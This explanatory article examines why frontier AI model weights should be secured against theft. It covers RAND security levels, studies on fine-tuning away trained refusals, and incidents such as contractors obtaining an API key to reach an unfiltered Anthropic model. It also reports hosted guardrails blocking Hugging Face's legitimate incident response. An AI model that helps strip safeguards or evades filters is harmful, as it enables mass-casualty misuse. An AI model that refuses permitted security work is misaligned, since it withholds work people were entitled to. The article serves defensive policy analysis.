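# Preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities as a reason to secure frontier AI model weights

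## Model weights, their theft, and the reasons for guarding them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever has them and enough computing power can run the model. Most companies that develop frontier models, the world's most capable AI systems, keep the weights secret and let customers use the models over the internet. Weight theft means copying a model's weights without the developer's permission, by hacking, through an insider or by physical access.

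Companies, governments and researchers give different reasons for preventing the theft of model weights. Weights are costly property, and a country that leads in AI may fear losing that lead to a rival. Another reason, called the nonproliferation rationale after the term from nuclear arms control, is that developers should secure weights to keep dangerous capabilities from people who would misuse them. A dangerous capability here means a model's ability to let some users cause mass harm they could not otherwise cause. The usual example is helping someone make a biological weapon.

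### From weights to a working model

A language model takes in text cut into short pieces called tokens and produces the next token through a long series of calculations that combine the text with numbers called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, and later rounds of training shape how it answers requests. Nearly all of the model's capabilities are stored in the weights.

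*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND and the source of much of the field's vocabulary, focuses on weights because they bring together all the expensive ingredients of a frontier model: computing power, data and improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Someone who has the weights does not need to repeat that work. They need only the model's architecture and enough computing power for inference, or running the trained model, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The architecture is the plan of calculations into which the weights fit. An engineer can memorise it and take it elsewhere, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

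Most users never handle a model's weights. With hosted access, they send requests to servers run by the developer or a cloud partner and receive only the model's output. This lets the developer apply safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm: trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. The developer can also alter or withdraw the model.

A person who holds a model's weights can run it on their own machines, where the developer can't apply filters, monitor use, ban users or shut the model down. The weights still include the model's trained refusals, but the holder can train the model further, which is known as fine-tuning. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point to research in which relatively few fine-tuning examples removed a model's safeguards and left its capabilities intact. They contrast this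 with manipulation through prompts, which may get a harmful answer from a hosted model for a while but doesn't give the user an unrestricted copy to pass on.

Hosted models differ in the same way from open-weight models, whose developers have deliberately published the weights for anyone to download. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted that publishing the weights makes use and misuse harder to monitor than providing access through a web page or a programming interface.

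In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models and data, was investigating a break-in by an AI agent and wanted a model to help analyse the evidence. It first tried hosted frontier models, but the evidence contained real attack commands and working exploits, and the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. ElcomSoft's *An AI agent broke into Hugging Face* quotes the company as saying that the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker." The investigators then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, on their own hardware, and it answered the requests. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that this way no attacker data or credentials left the company's systems. A thief with the weights of a closed model would have the same privacy and the same independence from providers.

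Weights also differ from an AI company's other secrets in who can use them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) compares them with the techniques and know-how used to build models. A stolen training method helps only a thief who has the chips, data and engineers to apply it, though that thief can reuse it for every later model. A stolen weight file provides "immediate, deployable capability" with no further research. The know-how may be worth more to a state with a large AI industry, but a small group without one could do little with it and would benefit mainly from the weights.

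### RAND's attackers and security levels

To find out what protecting weights would take, RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and compiled 38 methods of attack in nine groups. The methods include exploiting software flaws, misusing employees' credentials, tampering with suppliers' products, bribing or extorting staff, and breaking into buildings. A few are specific to AI, such as distillation, in which an attacker trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one and so gains some of its abilities without its weights. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods. Each group is a separate path to the weights, so even excellent software security does not protect them if a guard lets a stranger into the server room.

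RAND then sorted attackers by operational capacity (OC), a rough measure of the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. Each of its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, is the protection needed to stop the matching class of attacker.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop | Scale of one operation | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs (OC1) | One person with some professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
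| SL2 | Professional opportunists (OC2) | One broadly capable person, for several weeks, with their own tools | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
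| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state resources | Up to $10 million | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The handful of operations that the most capable states care about most |

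The classes describe operations, so the same country can appear in more than one row. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Whether a developer needs SL4 or SL5 against such a state therefore depends on how badly that state wants the model.

SL3 is the first level meant to stop terrorist organisations and insiders, whom RAND's experts agreed were a major source of risk. It cuts the number of people with access to the weights and makes the rest work through software that is hard to copy from. RAND's example system has two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, where weights not in production use sit on a network with no connection to the outside world. Because a frontier model fills terabytes of storage, limiting how fast data can leave slows a thief down, and SL4 includes hardware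 limits of this kind.

No level guarantees security. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its class of attacker, but RAND says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most operations by its class. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. They also disagreed about whether a developer must cut the number of people with access to the weights down to the low tens, which some called essential and others unworkable.

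In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve and thought reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group of engineers and security specialists, has since made SL5 its goal. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of the group's requirements, meant to make it possible for developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. The draft concentrates on buildings, chips and other things that take years to prepare.

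RAND's scale measures how well a model's weights are protected against theft. RAND said explicitly that the levels do not by themselves imply what outcome a developer should aim for. That depends on how much harm the theft would do, and the three rationales give different accounts of that harm.

### What counts as the loss

The commercial reason for developers to secure weights is that they are costly property that earns money. After a theft, the company still has its own copy but loses exclusivity. Gekker and colleagues describe weights as the end product of hundreds of millions of dollars of computing, data and engineering, which a thief can reproduce without doing the research. The company loses the revenue and competitive position that the investment would have brought, and the size of the loss depends heavily on whether the thief can compete for customers. The loss falls mainly on the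 company, which can weigh it against the price of better security, as with any other asset. RAND saw no great problem in organisations setting their own security goals when they are responsible mainly for their own economic well-being, but it saw a challenge when a failure has broad consequences for society.

The strategic rationale for guarding weights is to keep one country ahead of its rivals. The main concern is that a rival state, or a company close to one, would steal the weights and end a lead of months or years. Thiergart and colleagues consider a developer close to automating AI research, whose models could then speed up the creation of their successors. States would have strong incentives to take such a model, or to stop a rival from getting it. *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post by Harjas (2026) on the forum LessWrong, argues that the theft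 of a superhuman automated researcher would erase America's advantage at the worst moment and leave its companies without a lead they could use for safety work. The NSA, CISA and FBI reason similarly about distillation. Their September 2026 joint advisory on Chinese AI companies treats the practice as a threat to US technological leadership, although it involves no transfer of weights.

The nonproliferation rationale is concerned with the harm that new holders of the model would do to other people, not with the developer's financial losses or the country's technological lead. The main considerations are how many people would gain the power to do grave damage and whether anything would stop them. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI developer's rules for handling dangerous models, applied this reasoning to models that could significantly help people with a basic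 technical education make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Such a model could greatly increase the number of actors able to cause such damage, with no clear reason to expect defences to keep pace. The policy therefore required protection against theft by non-state thieves as well as misuse by customers. Most victims of a catastrophe would have no contract with the developer and no say in its security budget, so a company that counted only its own losses would tend to spend too little on protection.

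These motives often support the same security measures. Gekker and colleagues recommend tamper-resistant hardware for storing and running weights, and they cite all of the motives: protecting the developer's investment, preserving national competitiveness, and preventing the abuse of copies stripped of their safeguards. The motives can lead to different conclusions about a particular model if it is valuable but harmless, or cheap but dangerous.

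### The nonproliferation argument

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner summarises an argument whose premises she accepts but whose conclusion she rejects. AI is advancing quickly in fields such as coding and scientific research, and at some point it could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen. There are enough malicious people in the world to expect attempts, society cannot reliably prevent them, and a single success could kill thousands or millions. The argument's conclusion is that the only way to manage the risk is a strict regime to stop such models from spreading. The regime she describes would track advanced chips and build safeguards into models as well as lock down weights. Its purpose is to keep misusable AI from malicious actors, which is a separate aim from competition between great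 powers.

The case for securing weights is narrower, since it concerns theft alone. It has six premises:

1. Some models have dangerous capabilities.
2. Safeguards work only while the developer controls the weights.
3. Theft ends that control for good.
4. Some of those who obtain the weights would cause a catastrophe, by intent or through recklessness.
5. They could not soon get the same ability elsewhere.
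6. Security can prevent or delay the theft at an acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that the protection of a model's weights should rise with the model's dangerous capability.

Premises 2 and 3 explain why the weights need guarding. If safeguards survived theft, or if stolen copies could be recalled, a developer could tolerate a break-in and repair the damage afterwards. Premise 4 covers people who might cause a catastrophe by accident as well as terrorists. For example, a criminal gang could lose control of a computer worm, or a careless developer could set a powerful model to work with little supervision.

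Premise 5 makes the argument depend on uplift, which is the increase in a person's or group's chance of succeeding at a harmful task when they use the model, compared with the other means they have. Those means include textbooks, hired experts, open-weight models and hosted models with poor safeguards. If an equally capable model will be free to download in three months, the theft adds only what the thief can do in those three months. If the developer publishes the weights itself, there is no longer any value in securing particular copies, which is why RAND left such models out of its study.

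Premise 6 brings in cost, and a simple inequality shows why the conclusion comes in degrees. Let Δp be the amount by which a security measure lowers the chance of theft, H the extra harm to expect if a theft takes place, and C the cost of the measure, including slower research. The measure is worth its cost when

Δp × H > C.

Suppose a measure costs $100 million and lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points. It pays for itself if H, the expected extra harm from a theft, is above $1 billion. H might be many times that for a model that could help start a pandemic, and it will be lower for a model that can do little damage. Nobody can estimate H with much precision, and putting a dollar value on a mass-casualty attack is also difficult. But H grows with dangerous capability, so measures that would be extravagant for one model can be reasonable for a more dangerous one. The same calculation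 applies to a measure that only delays theft, with H standing for the harm avoided during the delay.

Some developers already follow a rule like this. Anthropic defines Capability Thresholds, levels of ability at which it must upgrade a model's protections, including those against weight theft.

The six premises also require less than the strict regime that Toner rejects. They can hold even if a capability eventually spreads and other defences against misuse are needed. Toner supports limited, targeted efforts to delay a dangerous capability becoming widely available, and is open to including weight security in a broader strategy. Her main objection is that any fixed level of capability soon becomes cheap to reproduce, which bears on premise 5 and on how much a delay is worth.

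## Why stolen weights cannot be taken back

The second premise of the nonproliferation argument is that safeguards work only while the developer controls the weights. The third is that theft ends that control permanently. Both concern how models work more than what thieves want, so researchers can test them fairly directly. The evidence so far mostly supports them, although two lines of research could make them less true of future models.

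### What a developer can do while it hosts a model

A hosted model has several layers of protection, and most of them are outside the weights. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) sort safeguards by how much control the developer needs over where the model runs. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data needs the least control, followed by training the model to refuse. Filters need more because they are separate programs that run alongside the model. Rules about who may use the model need the most.

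| What the developer does | Effect on a hosted model | What remains after a theft |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves dangerous knowledge out of training | The model lacks that knowledge | The gap remains unless the thief fills it |
| Trains the model to refuse | The model declines harmful requests | The copy still refuses until the thief trains it not to |
| Filters requests and answers | Separate programs block dangerous text | Nothing |
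| Monitors use | Staff and software search the logs for misuse | Nothing |
| Bans users | The developer closes accounts and cancels keys | Nothing |
| Patches the model | All users get the corrected version | The thief keeps the old version |
| Withdraws the model | Customers lose access | The thief keeps access |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights, according to the ai.rud.is post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the report. Fable 5 has broader blocking filters, and Mythos 5 is available only by invitation. Someone who stole Fable 5's weights would therefore also have Mythos 5, without either model's filters.

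Monitoring can catch misuse that no single request would reveal. Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, ai.rud.is reports, because a hacking campaign or a weapons project may consist of many requests that look harmless one by one. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) describes how the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research aimed to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In the cases of cyber misuse in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), the company disrupted the activity, used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards, and shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies where appropriate.

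Hosted safeguards also fail, and people regularly find prompts that get around them. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of the agency's 2024 report on open-weight models, acknowledges this but notes that the developer of a hosted model can respond, for example by screening the data users send. Such responses don't work reliably once other people have the weights. Premise 2 therefore requires only that the developer can repair hosted safeguards, and that it loses this ability when someone takes the weights.

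Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation may make stealing weights more attractive, because they make it harder to use a hosted model's abilities without its safeguards. According to ai.rud.is, this is one of the trends that Anthropic expects to make weight security harder.

### A stolen key compared with a stolen model

In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that lets a program send requests to a hosted model. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic disclosed the incident in its *Risk Report* (2026). According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors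 could reach Mythos Preview with no filters blocking dangerous biology. Nobody took any weights, and Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day.

Hosting the model did not prevent about two weeks of unauthorised access, because the 90 minutes began only when Anthropic heard of the problem. But hosting made the access easy to end, since the key worked only while Anthropic's servers accepted it. The company also had logs of what the contractors had done. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi (2026) notes that the company reviewed these logs and judged the risk to be low.

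A larger failure on the same platforms shows how useful such records can be. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting intended for internal use switched off the biology filters for roughly 50,000 contractors, who had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged. But Anthropic still had the conversations and later used another model to search them. The Next Web reports that this search marked 1,197 as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from safety testing. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

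If the contractors had copied the weights of Mythos Preview instead, Anthropic could still have cancelled the key and repaired the flaw, but neither step would have affected the copy. Anthropic could have called the police, who might have found the contractors and seized their computers, and it could have warned governments what the model could do. But it could not have found out how many copies existed, what anyone was asking them, or whether someone had removed the refusals.

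Some of what a person gains from a hosted model is also permanent. The contractors could have saved the answers they received, and thezvi worried most that they had used the access for distillation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts that bring a real improvement on tests of high-risk abilities. A model trained this way would be as hard to recall as a stolen one. But distillation takes many requests, so the developer may notice them and cut them off partway.

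### Removing the refusals that come with the copy

Trained refusals are the main safeguard that remains in stolen weights, so premise 2 depends heavily on how easy the refusals are to remove. Dombrowski and colleagues, at the research organisation FAR.AI, measured this in two families of open-weight models. They tested Llama-3 models from Meta with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, or individual weights, and Qwen-2.5 models from Alibaba with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

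The researchers tested models with and without their safeguards. They measured compliance with dangerous requests, including 283 questions about biological weapons, and separately measured knowledge with harmless multiple-choice questions about related biology. They multiplied the two results to get a rough score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The safety gap is the difference between the scores before and after the safeguards were removed.

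With their safeguards in place, the Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous biology requests, but compliance rose to as much as 95% when the safeguards were removed. Scores on the knowledge test barely changed, which suggests that safety training had taught the models to withhold information they still had. Those scores rose with model size, from around 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest.

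The gap therefore widened as models grew. For example, at the ends of these ranges, a model with 85% accuracy would score about 0.04 if it complied with 5% of requests (0.85 × 0.05) and about 0.81 if it complied with 95%. A model with 55% accuracy would score only 0.52 at 95% compliance. Refusals kept most of the original models below 0.05 whatever their size, even though larger models knew more. A developer who tests only the version with refusals will underestimate the capabilities a thief would have, and the error will be larger for a more capable model.

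Retraining models to remove refusals typically made their answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, with less damage to larger models. A second technique, which needs no training, left the quality of answers almost unchanged. NTIA cites research from 2023 in which removing the safety training of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model cost less than $200.

These results are an imperfect guide to what would happen with a stolen frontier model. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards and both now well behind the frontier. Their score is also a proxy, and may be too high if models are worse at answering dangerous biology questions than harmless ones. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 complied more often than the other models even before the researchers changed it.

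Stronger forms of safety training have not done much better. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reviewed techniques designed to make safeguards resist tampering and found that other researchers could consistently undo them within several hundred steps of further training (small adjustments of the weights), and sometimes far fewer. In the paper's own tests, a leading technique called circuit breaking quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text. Someone who only wanted to adapt a stolen model to a new job might therefore disable its safeguards by accident.

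### Three meanings of "irreversible"

People who call weight theft irreversible may mean that the copies cannot be recalled, that the safeguards cannot be restored, or that the harm cannot be undone.

Weights are ordinary digital files, so anyone who has them can make perfect copies and hide them. NTIA wrote that the release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed", and the 2025 International AI Safety Report reached the same conclusion about published models. A theft may be slightly easier to reverse, because if the police quickly arrest an insider who acted alone, they may recover the only stolen copy. But the developer could never be sure of that, and would have to plan as if there were others.

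Restoring safeguards would be difficult even if there were only one stolen copy. Software companies repair flaws by sending out updates, which works because most customers want the repair. Someone who has removed a model's refusals has no reason to put them back. The developer can keep improving the versions it hosts, but those improvements will not reach the stolen copy.

Whether the harm can be undone depends on what people do with the model. A bank can repay customers after a fraud, but nobody can bring back the victims of an epidemic. A customer who got around the safeguards of a hosted model might also cause irreversible harm without any theft, and the theft of a harmless model may never lead to such harm.

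In almost every weight theft, even of a mediocre chatbot, the developer loses control over the copies and their safeguards. These losses alone do not justify expensive security, but they matter when a model could help someone do severe and permanent damage, because the developer can't respond to a first misuse by making the next one harder. The risk also lasts as long as somebody keeps a working copy. Suppose, for illustration, that access to some model carried a 1% chance per year of leading to a catastrophe. The chance would be about 0.04% over two weeks of access and almost 10% over ten years. This assumes that the model remains equally dangerous throughout, and that the people who have it could not do the same with another model.

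### Leaks, open release and secret theft

The best-known case of a developer losing control of its weights is the leak of Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion parameters, in February of that year and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link on the forum 4chan to a file-sharing download that anyone could use. Meta sent takedown requests, but copies continued to circulate, and within weeks programmers were running the smaller versions on laptops.

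From then on, LLaMA was in practice an open-weight model despite its licence. That July, Meta deliberately published the weights of LLaMA's successor, Llama 2. The leak is good evidence for premise 3, since a large company with a clear legal claim could not get its model back. It does not show that a leak will lead to catastrophe, because LLaMA was too weak to help anyone much with mass harm.

A thief may keep the weights secret rather than publish them, to use them without attracting attention or to sell access. Fewer people could then misuse the model than after a public leak, but secrecy also removes the benefits of openness. According to NTIA, published weights let outside researchers look for flaws, auditors check a developer's claims, and security teams build defences with the same model that attackers have. The developer may not even know about a secret theft, in which case nobody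 will prepare for the consequences.

A thief can sell the weights, publish them or lose them to another thief, so a theft that begins with one holder can become a public leak years later. People who obtain a model also pass on altered versions. Modified text models without safeguards are already widespread, according to the University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks*.

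### What a thief would still need

Copying the weights does not provide the computers to run them. A large model has to fit in the fast memory of the chips that run it, which gives a simple lower limit:

number of chips ≥ size of the weights ÷ memory per chip.

The H100, a widely used AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, has 80 gigabytes of this memory. The largest Llama-3 model has 405 billion parameters and takes up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least 11 H100s. Storing each parameter in one byte halves the size and reduces the minimum to six. Dombrowski and colleagues used a compressed version of this kind when they removed the model's safeguards with eight H100s.

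Developers generally don't disclose the size of their closed frontier models, but RAND describes them as filling terabytes of storage, which allows a rough estimate of what a thief would spend to run one. Two terabytes of weights would need at least 25 H100s. To leave some memory for the text the model is processing, a thief might use four servers with eight chips each. At an assumed rental price of $3 per chip per hour, the 32 chips would cost $96 an hour, about $16,000 a week or $840,000 a year. A model several times larger would cost several times as much, while compression or newer chips with more memory would reduce the number of chips needed.

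Hardware is therefore a smaller obstacle for an organised group than for a lone amateur. A year of rental in this example costs less than the $1 million that RAND allows for a single operation by a cybercrime syndicate or a well-resourced terrorist organisation, and a project might need only a few weeks. The thief would also need engineers who can set up the model, and would have to buy the chips or rent them without arousing suspicion. The number of chips also limits how much the model can be used. One set of servers can answer a small team's questions, but running many thousands of AI agents at once would take far more servers.

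A stolen copy also becomes outdated. The thief receives no new versions or help from the developer, and the model's knowledge of events stops at the end of its training. This matters a good deal for some uses, such as hacking, because software companies fix the flaws the model knew how to exploit. Knowledge of laboratory biology goes out of date more slowly. The thief can also make the copy more capable than it was when stolen by training it further or connecting it to search engines and other software.

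### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Refusals are easy to remove because the weights still contain the knowledge the model was trained to withhold. If the model never learned the dangerous material, a thief would have to teach it. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested this by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. For some models, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training text. Their stricter filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8% of the text in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage. A more selective filter had a small AI model review the flagged documents, and used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

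The filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on tests of general ability. They did much worse on questions about the removed biology, scoring at the level of random guessing in one test format. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining the models on roughly 24,000 scientific documents. The filtered models largely resisted 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this retraining, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

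This result weakens premise 2, because it describes a safeguard that would still work after a theft. It is unclear how well the safeguard would work in a stolen frontier model. The retraining took about 17 hours on two chips, and a group with enough hardware to run a frontier model could do much more retraining. The filtered models were also tiny compared with frontier models. A far more capable model might work out some of the missing material from the general biology it had learned. Multiple-choice questions also would not show whether such a model could guide someone through a practical project.

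A thief could also give the model the missing information in a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions and found that filtered models answered them well when given the relevant passage. Adding circuit breaking made it harder for the models to use such passages, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied passages. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right document can also read it without a model's help. That is reassuring when the danger lies in a single fact, but less so when the user needs help to combine many documents or to understand why an experiment failed.

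The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in comments quoted by NTIA, noted that less than a month after the release of Evo, a specialised biology model, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a group of viruses that infect humans. The centre concluded that a developer's decision to leave out a dangerous capability is "far from final" once the weights are public.

Filtering training data works better against some dangers than others. Specialised knowledge of pathogens makes up little of the data, and a developer can remove it without much damage to the rest. But the ability to attack computer systems overlaps heavily with ordinary programming, which is one of the main things customers pay for. Even in biology, legitimate researchers may want the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company hosting a filtered model could keep this material in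 a separate database that only trusted users can access. Someone who stole the weights would then also have to steal the database or assemble a substitute.

### Weights that run only on approved hardware

Another approach is to make the stolen file useless on the thief's own machines. The developer would encrypt the weights and keep the key in a protected part of a chip. The chip would decrypt the weights only after checking that it was running approved software, and would prevent the rest of the computer from reading them. A thief who copied the encrypted file would have only meaningless numbers. If the chips also needed regular permission from the developer, the developer could withhold it to disable a model on machines that someone else had taken.

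Much of this has yet to be built or widely used. Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research which areas of AI security most needed work. Confidential computing, which protects weights and other sensitive components inside secure parts of a chip while a model runs, ranked fourth in importance, and developing a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

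Such hardware would have to protect every usable copy, including those on cloud partners' servers and those the developer's researchers use for experiments. An insider with permission to decrypt the weights, or an attacker who found a flaw in the chip, could still extract them. An unencrypted copy would then run on any suitable hardware, because the weights are not tied to a particular machine. Approved hardware would therefore make a successful theft less likely, but the developer still could not recall an unencrypted copy.

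## How much a stolen model would add to the risk of biological and chemical weapons

The first premise of the nonproliferation argument is that some models have dangerous capabilities. Its defenders usually point to biological weapons, because an infectious agent spreads by itself, so even a small group that released one could do great damage. Company policies usually list chemical weapons alongside biological ones. But a chemical does not multiply, so the harm depends more on how much an attacker can make and disperse. Researchers have also studied AI's effect on chemical attacks much less than its effect on biological ones.

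### What uplift measures

Uplift is the difference between two chances of success. If p₀ is a group's chance with its other means alone and p₁ its chance when it also uses the model, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀.

The estimate of how much risk a stolen model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares a non-expert who has a model with one who has "public tools alone", such as a search engine. A developer deciding how well to guard its weights needs to compare its model with open-weight models, because people who want a dangerous model can already download those.

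The table shows the difference this makes if 20 groups a year try to make and release a dangerous agent. All the numbers are invented.

| Means available to every group | Chance of success per attempt | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|
| Internet and books | 0.1% | 0.02 |
| The same, plus an open-weight model | 0.4% | 0.08 |
| The same, plus the stolen model | 0.5% | 0.10 |

Compared with the internet and books, the stolen model adds 0.08 successes a year, or about one every 12 years. But if the open-weight model is already available, the theft adds only 0.02, or one every 50 years. If each success does $100 billion of damage, those 0.02 successes amount to $2 billion of expected harm a year, and a security measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points is worth $200 million a year.

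The result depends on who has the model. If only two of the 20 groups obtain the stolen copy, the added harm falls to a tenth. If the stolen model leads ten more groups to try, expected successes rise to 0.15 a year.

Researchers often report the ratio p₁/p₀ instead of the difference. Rises from 0.1% to 0.5% and from 10% to 50% are both five-fold, but over 20 attempts the first adds an average of 0.08 successes and the second adds eight.

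A model's test scores also don't measure uplift. A model may answer many questions about pathogens correctly and still add nothing to what its user could find in a library. Uplift also depends on the user, who may ask the wrong question or believe a wrong answer, and the scores cover only the model by itself.

Total risk also depends on factors such as the number of attempts, the supply of materials and public health defences. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that humans would cause, deliberately or by accident, an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. In a follow-up survey, the forecasters imagined a trial in which AI made novices five times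 as likely to succeed at laboratory work, and their median estimate roughly doubled, from 0.3% to 0.7%.

### Novices and skilled teams

A model could increase the number of people able to carry out an attack by helping those with little training make a biological or chemical agent that experts already know how to make. It could also increase the damage that the most capable attackers could do by helping a skilled team design a new agent worse than any known. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes this second effect as raising the ceiling, which AI agents do by letting experts test and revise far more designs than before.

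Many people fall between these two groups. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, says that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A trained biologist who has never worked with viruses already has much of the practical skill that a novice lacks.

*How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users hid their countries while asking Claude for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. This is suspicious but does not prove that they planned an attack, since a legitimate researcher in a country where Claude is unavailable might also hide their location.

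Keeping a model from novices may take less security than keeping it from teams able to design a new weapon. Few novices could steal a frontier model themselves, so the aim is to stop the criminals or disgruntled insiders who might sell or publish it. SL3, the level RAND designed to stop such thieves, might be enough. Teams able to design a new weapon could do more with the model, and they are more likely to have a government or another wealthy backer. That backer may also be able to mount the year-long, 100-person operations that SL4 is meant to stop but SL3 is not.

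Anthropic made a similar distinction for misuse by customers. In May 2025 it first applied ASL-3, a set of safeguards and security measures. When it announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2026) said the deployment part of ASL-3 was mainly meant to prevent misuse by people with fairly modest resources and expertise. It had expected some later capability thresholds to require strong protection against misuse by states, which it doubted a single company could achieve.

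A state weapons programme already employs experts, so a model may add little to its chance of making a known agent. The argument for SL4 therefore relies mostly on models helping experts do more than they otherwise could, and trials have produced very little evidence about this. A researcher who co-wrote the main laboratory trial with novices explains why in a piece for the evaluation organisation METR (2026). Expert teams are harder to recruit than novices, success at new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and the work needs closer oversight.

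### The 2023 study of stripped safeguards

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) describe a small experiment, the first aimed directly at the spread of weights. They asked 17 people, from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, to pretend to be terrorists looking for a way to obtain a virus from a past pandemic. The researchers chose a virus that they thought would probably fail to spread today because so many people have some immunity.

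Each participant asked two versions of Meta's Llama 2 the same kind of openly malicious question. One version still had its trained refusals, and the other, called "Spicy", had been fine-tuned to drop them. The ordinary version nearly always refused, while Spicy nearly always tried to help. Within one to three hours, some participants had most of the key information for at least one route to the virus. None had everything they needed, though one came very close.

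The researchers found that Spicy could take a user through the easiest route in about 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise its false answers, which would be hard for a novice. About $20 of extra training on virology papers did not noticeably improve the model.

The study had no group that used only the internet, so it could not measure uplift. It showed how removing refusals changes a model's answers, which is evidence for the second premise of the nonproliferation argument more than the first. Gopal and colleagues acknowledged that online resources and scientific publications contained enough information to map out several routes. Their warning was about future models, which they expected to be more capable and make fewer errors.

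### Virology tests and novices at a computer

By early 2025, models were doing better than specialists on written questions. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about practical problems that researchers face when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own areas scored 22.1%. The model outperformed 94% of the virologists.

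These scores are strong evidence that a model can give expert-level advice, but weaker evidence about what a novice would do with it. The marking is strict, since an answer counts only if it identifies every correct statement in a list, but at 43.8% the model still got more than half the questions wrong. An expert might notice the mistakes, but a beginner probably would not.

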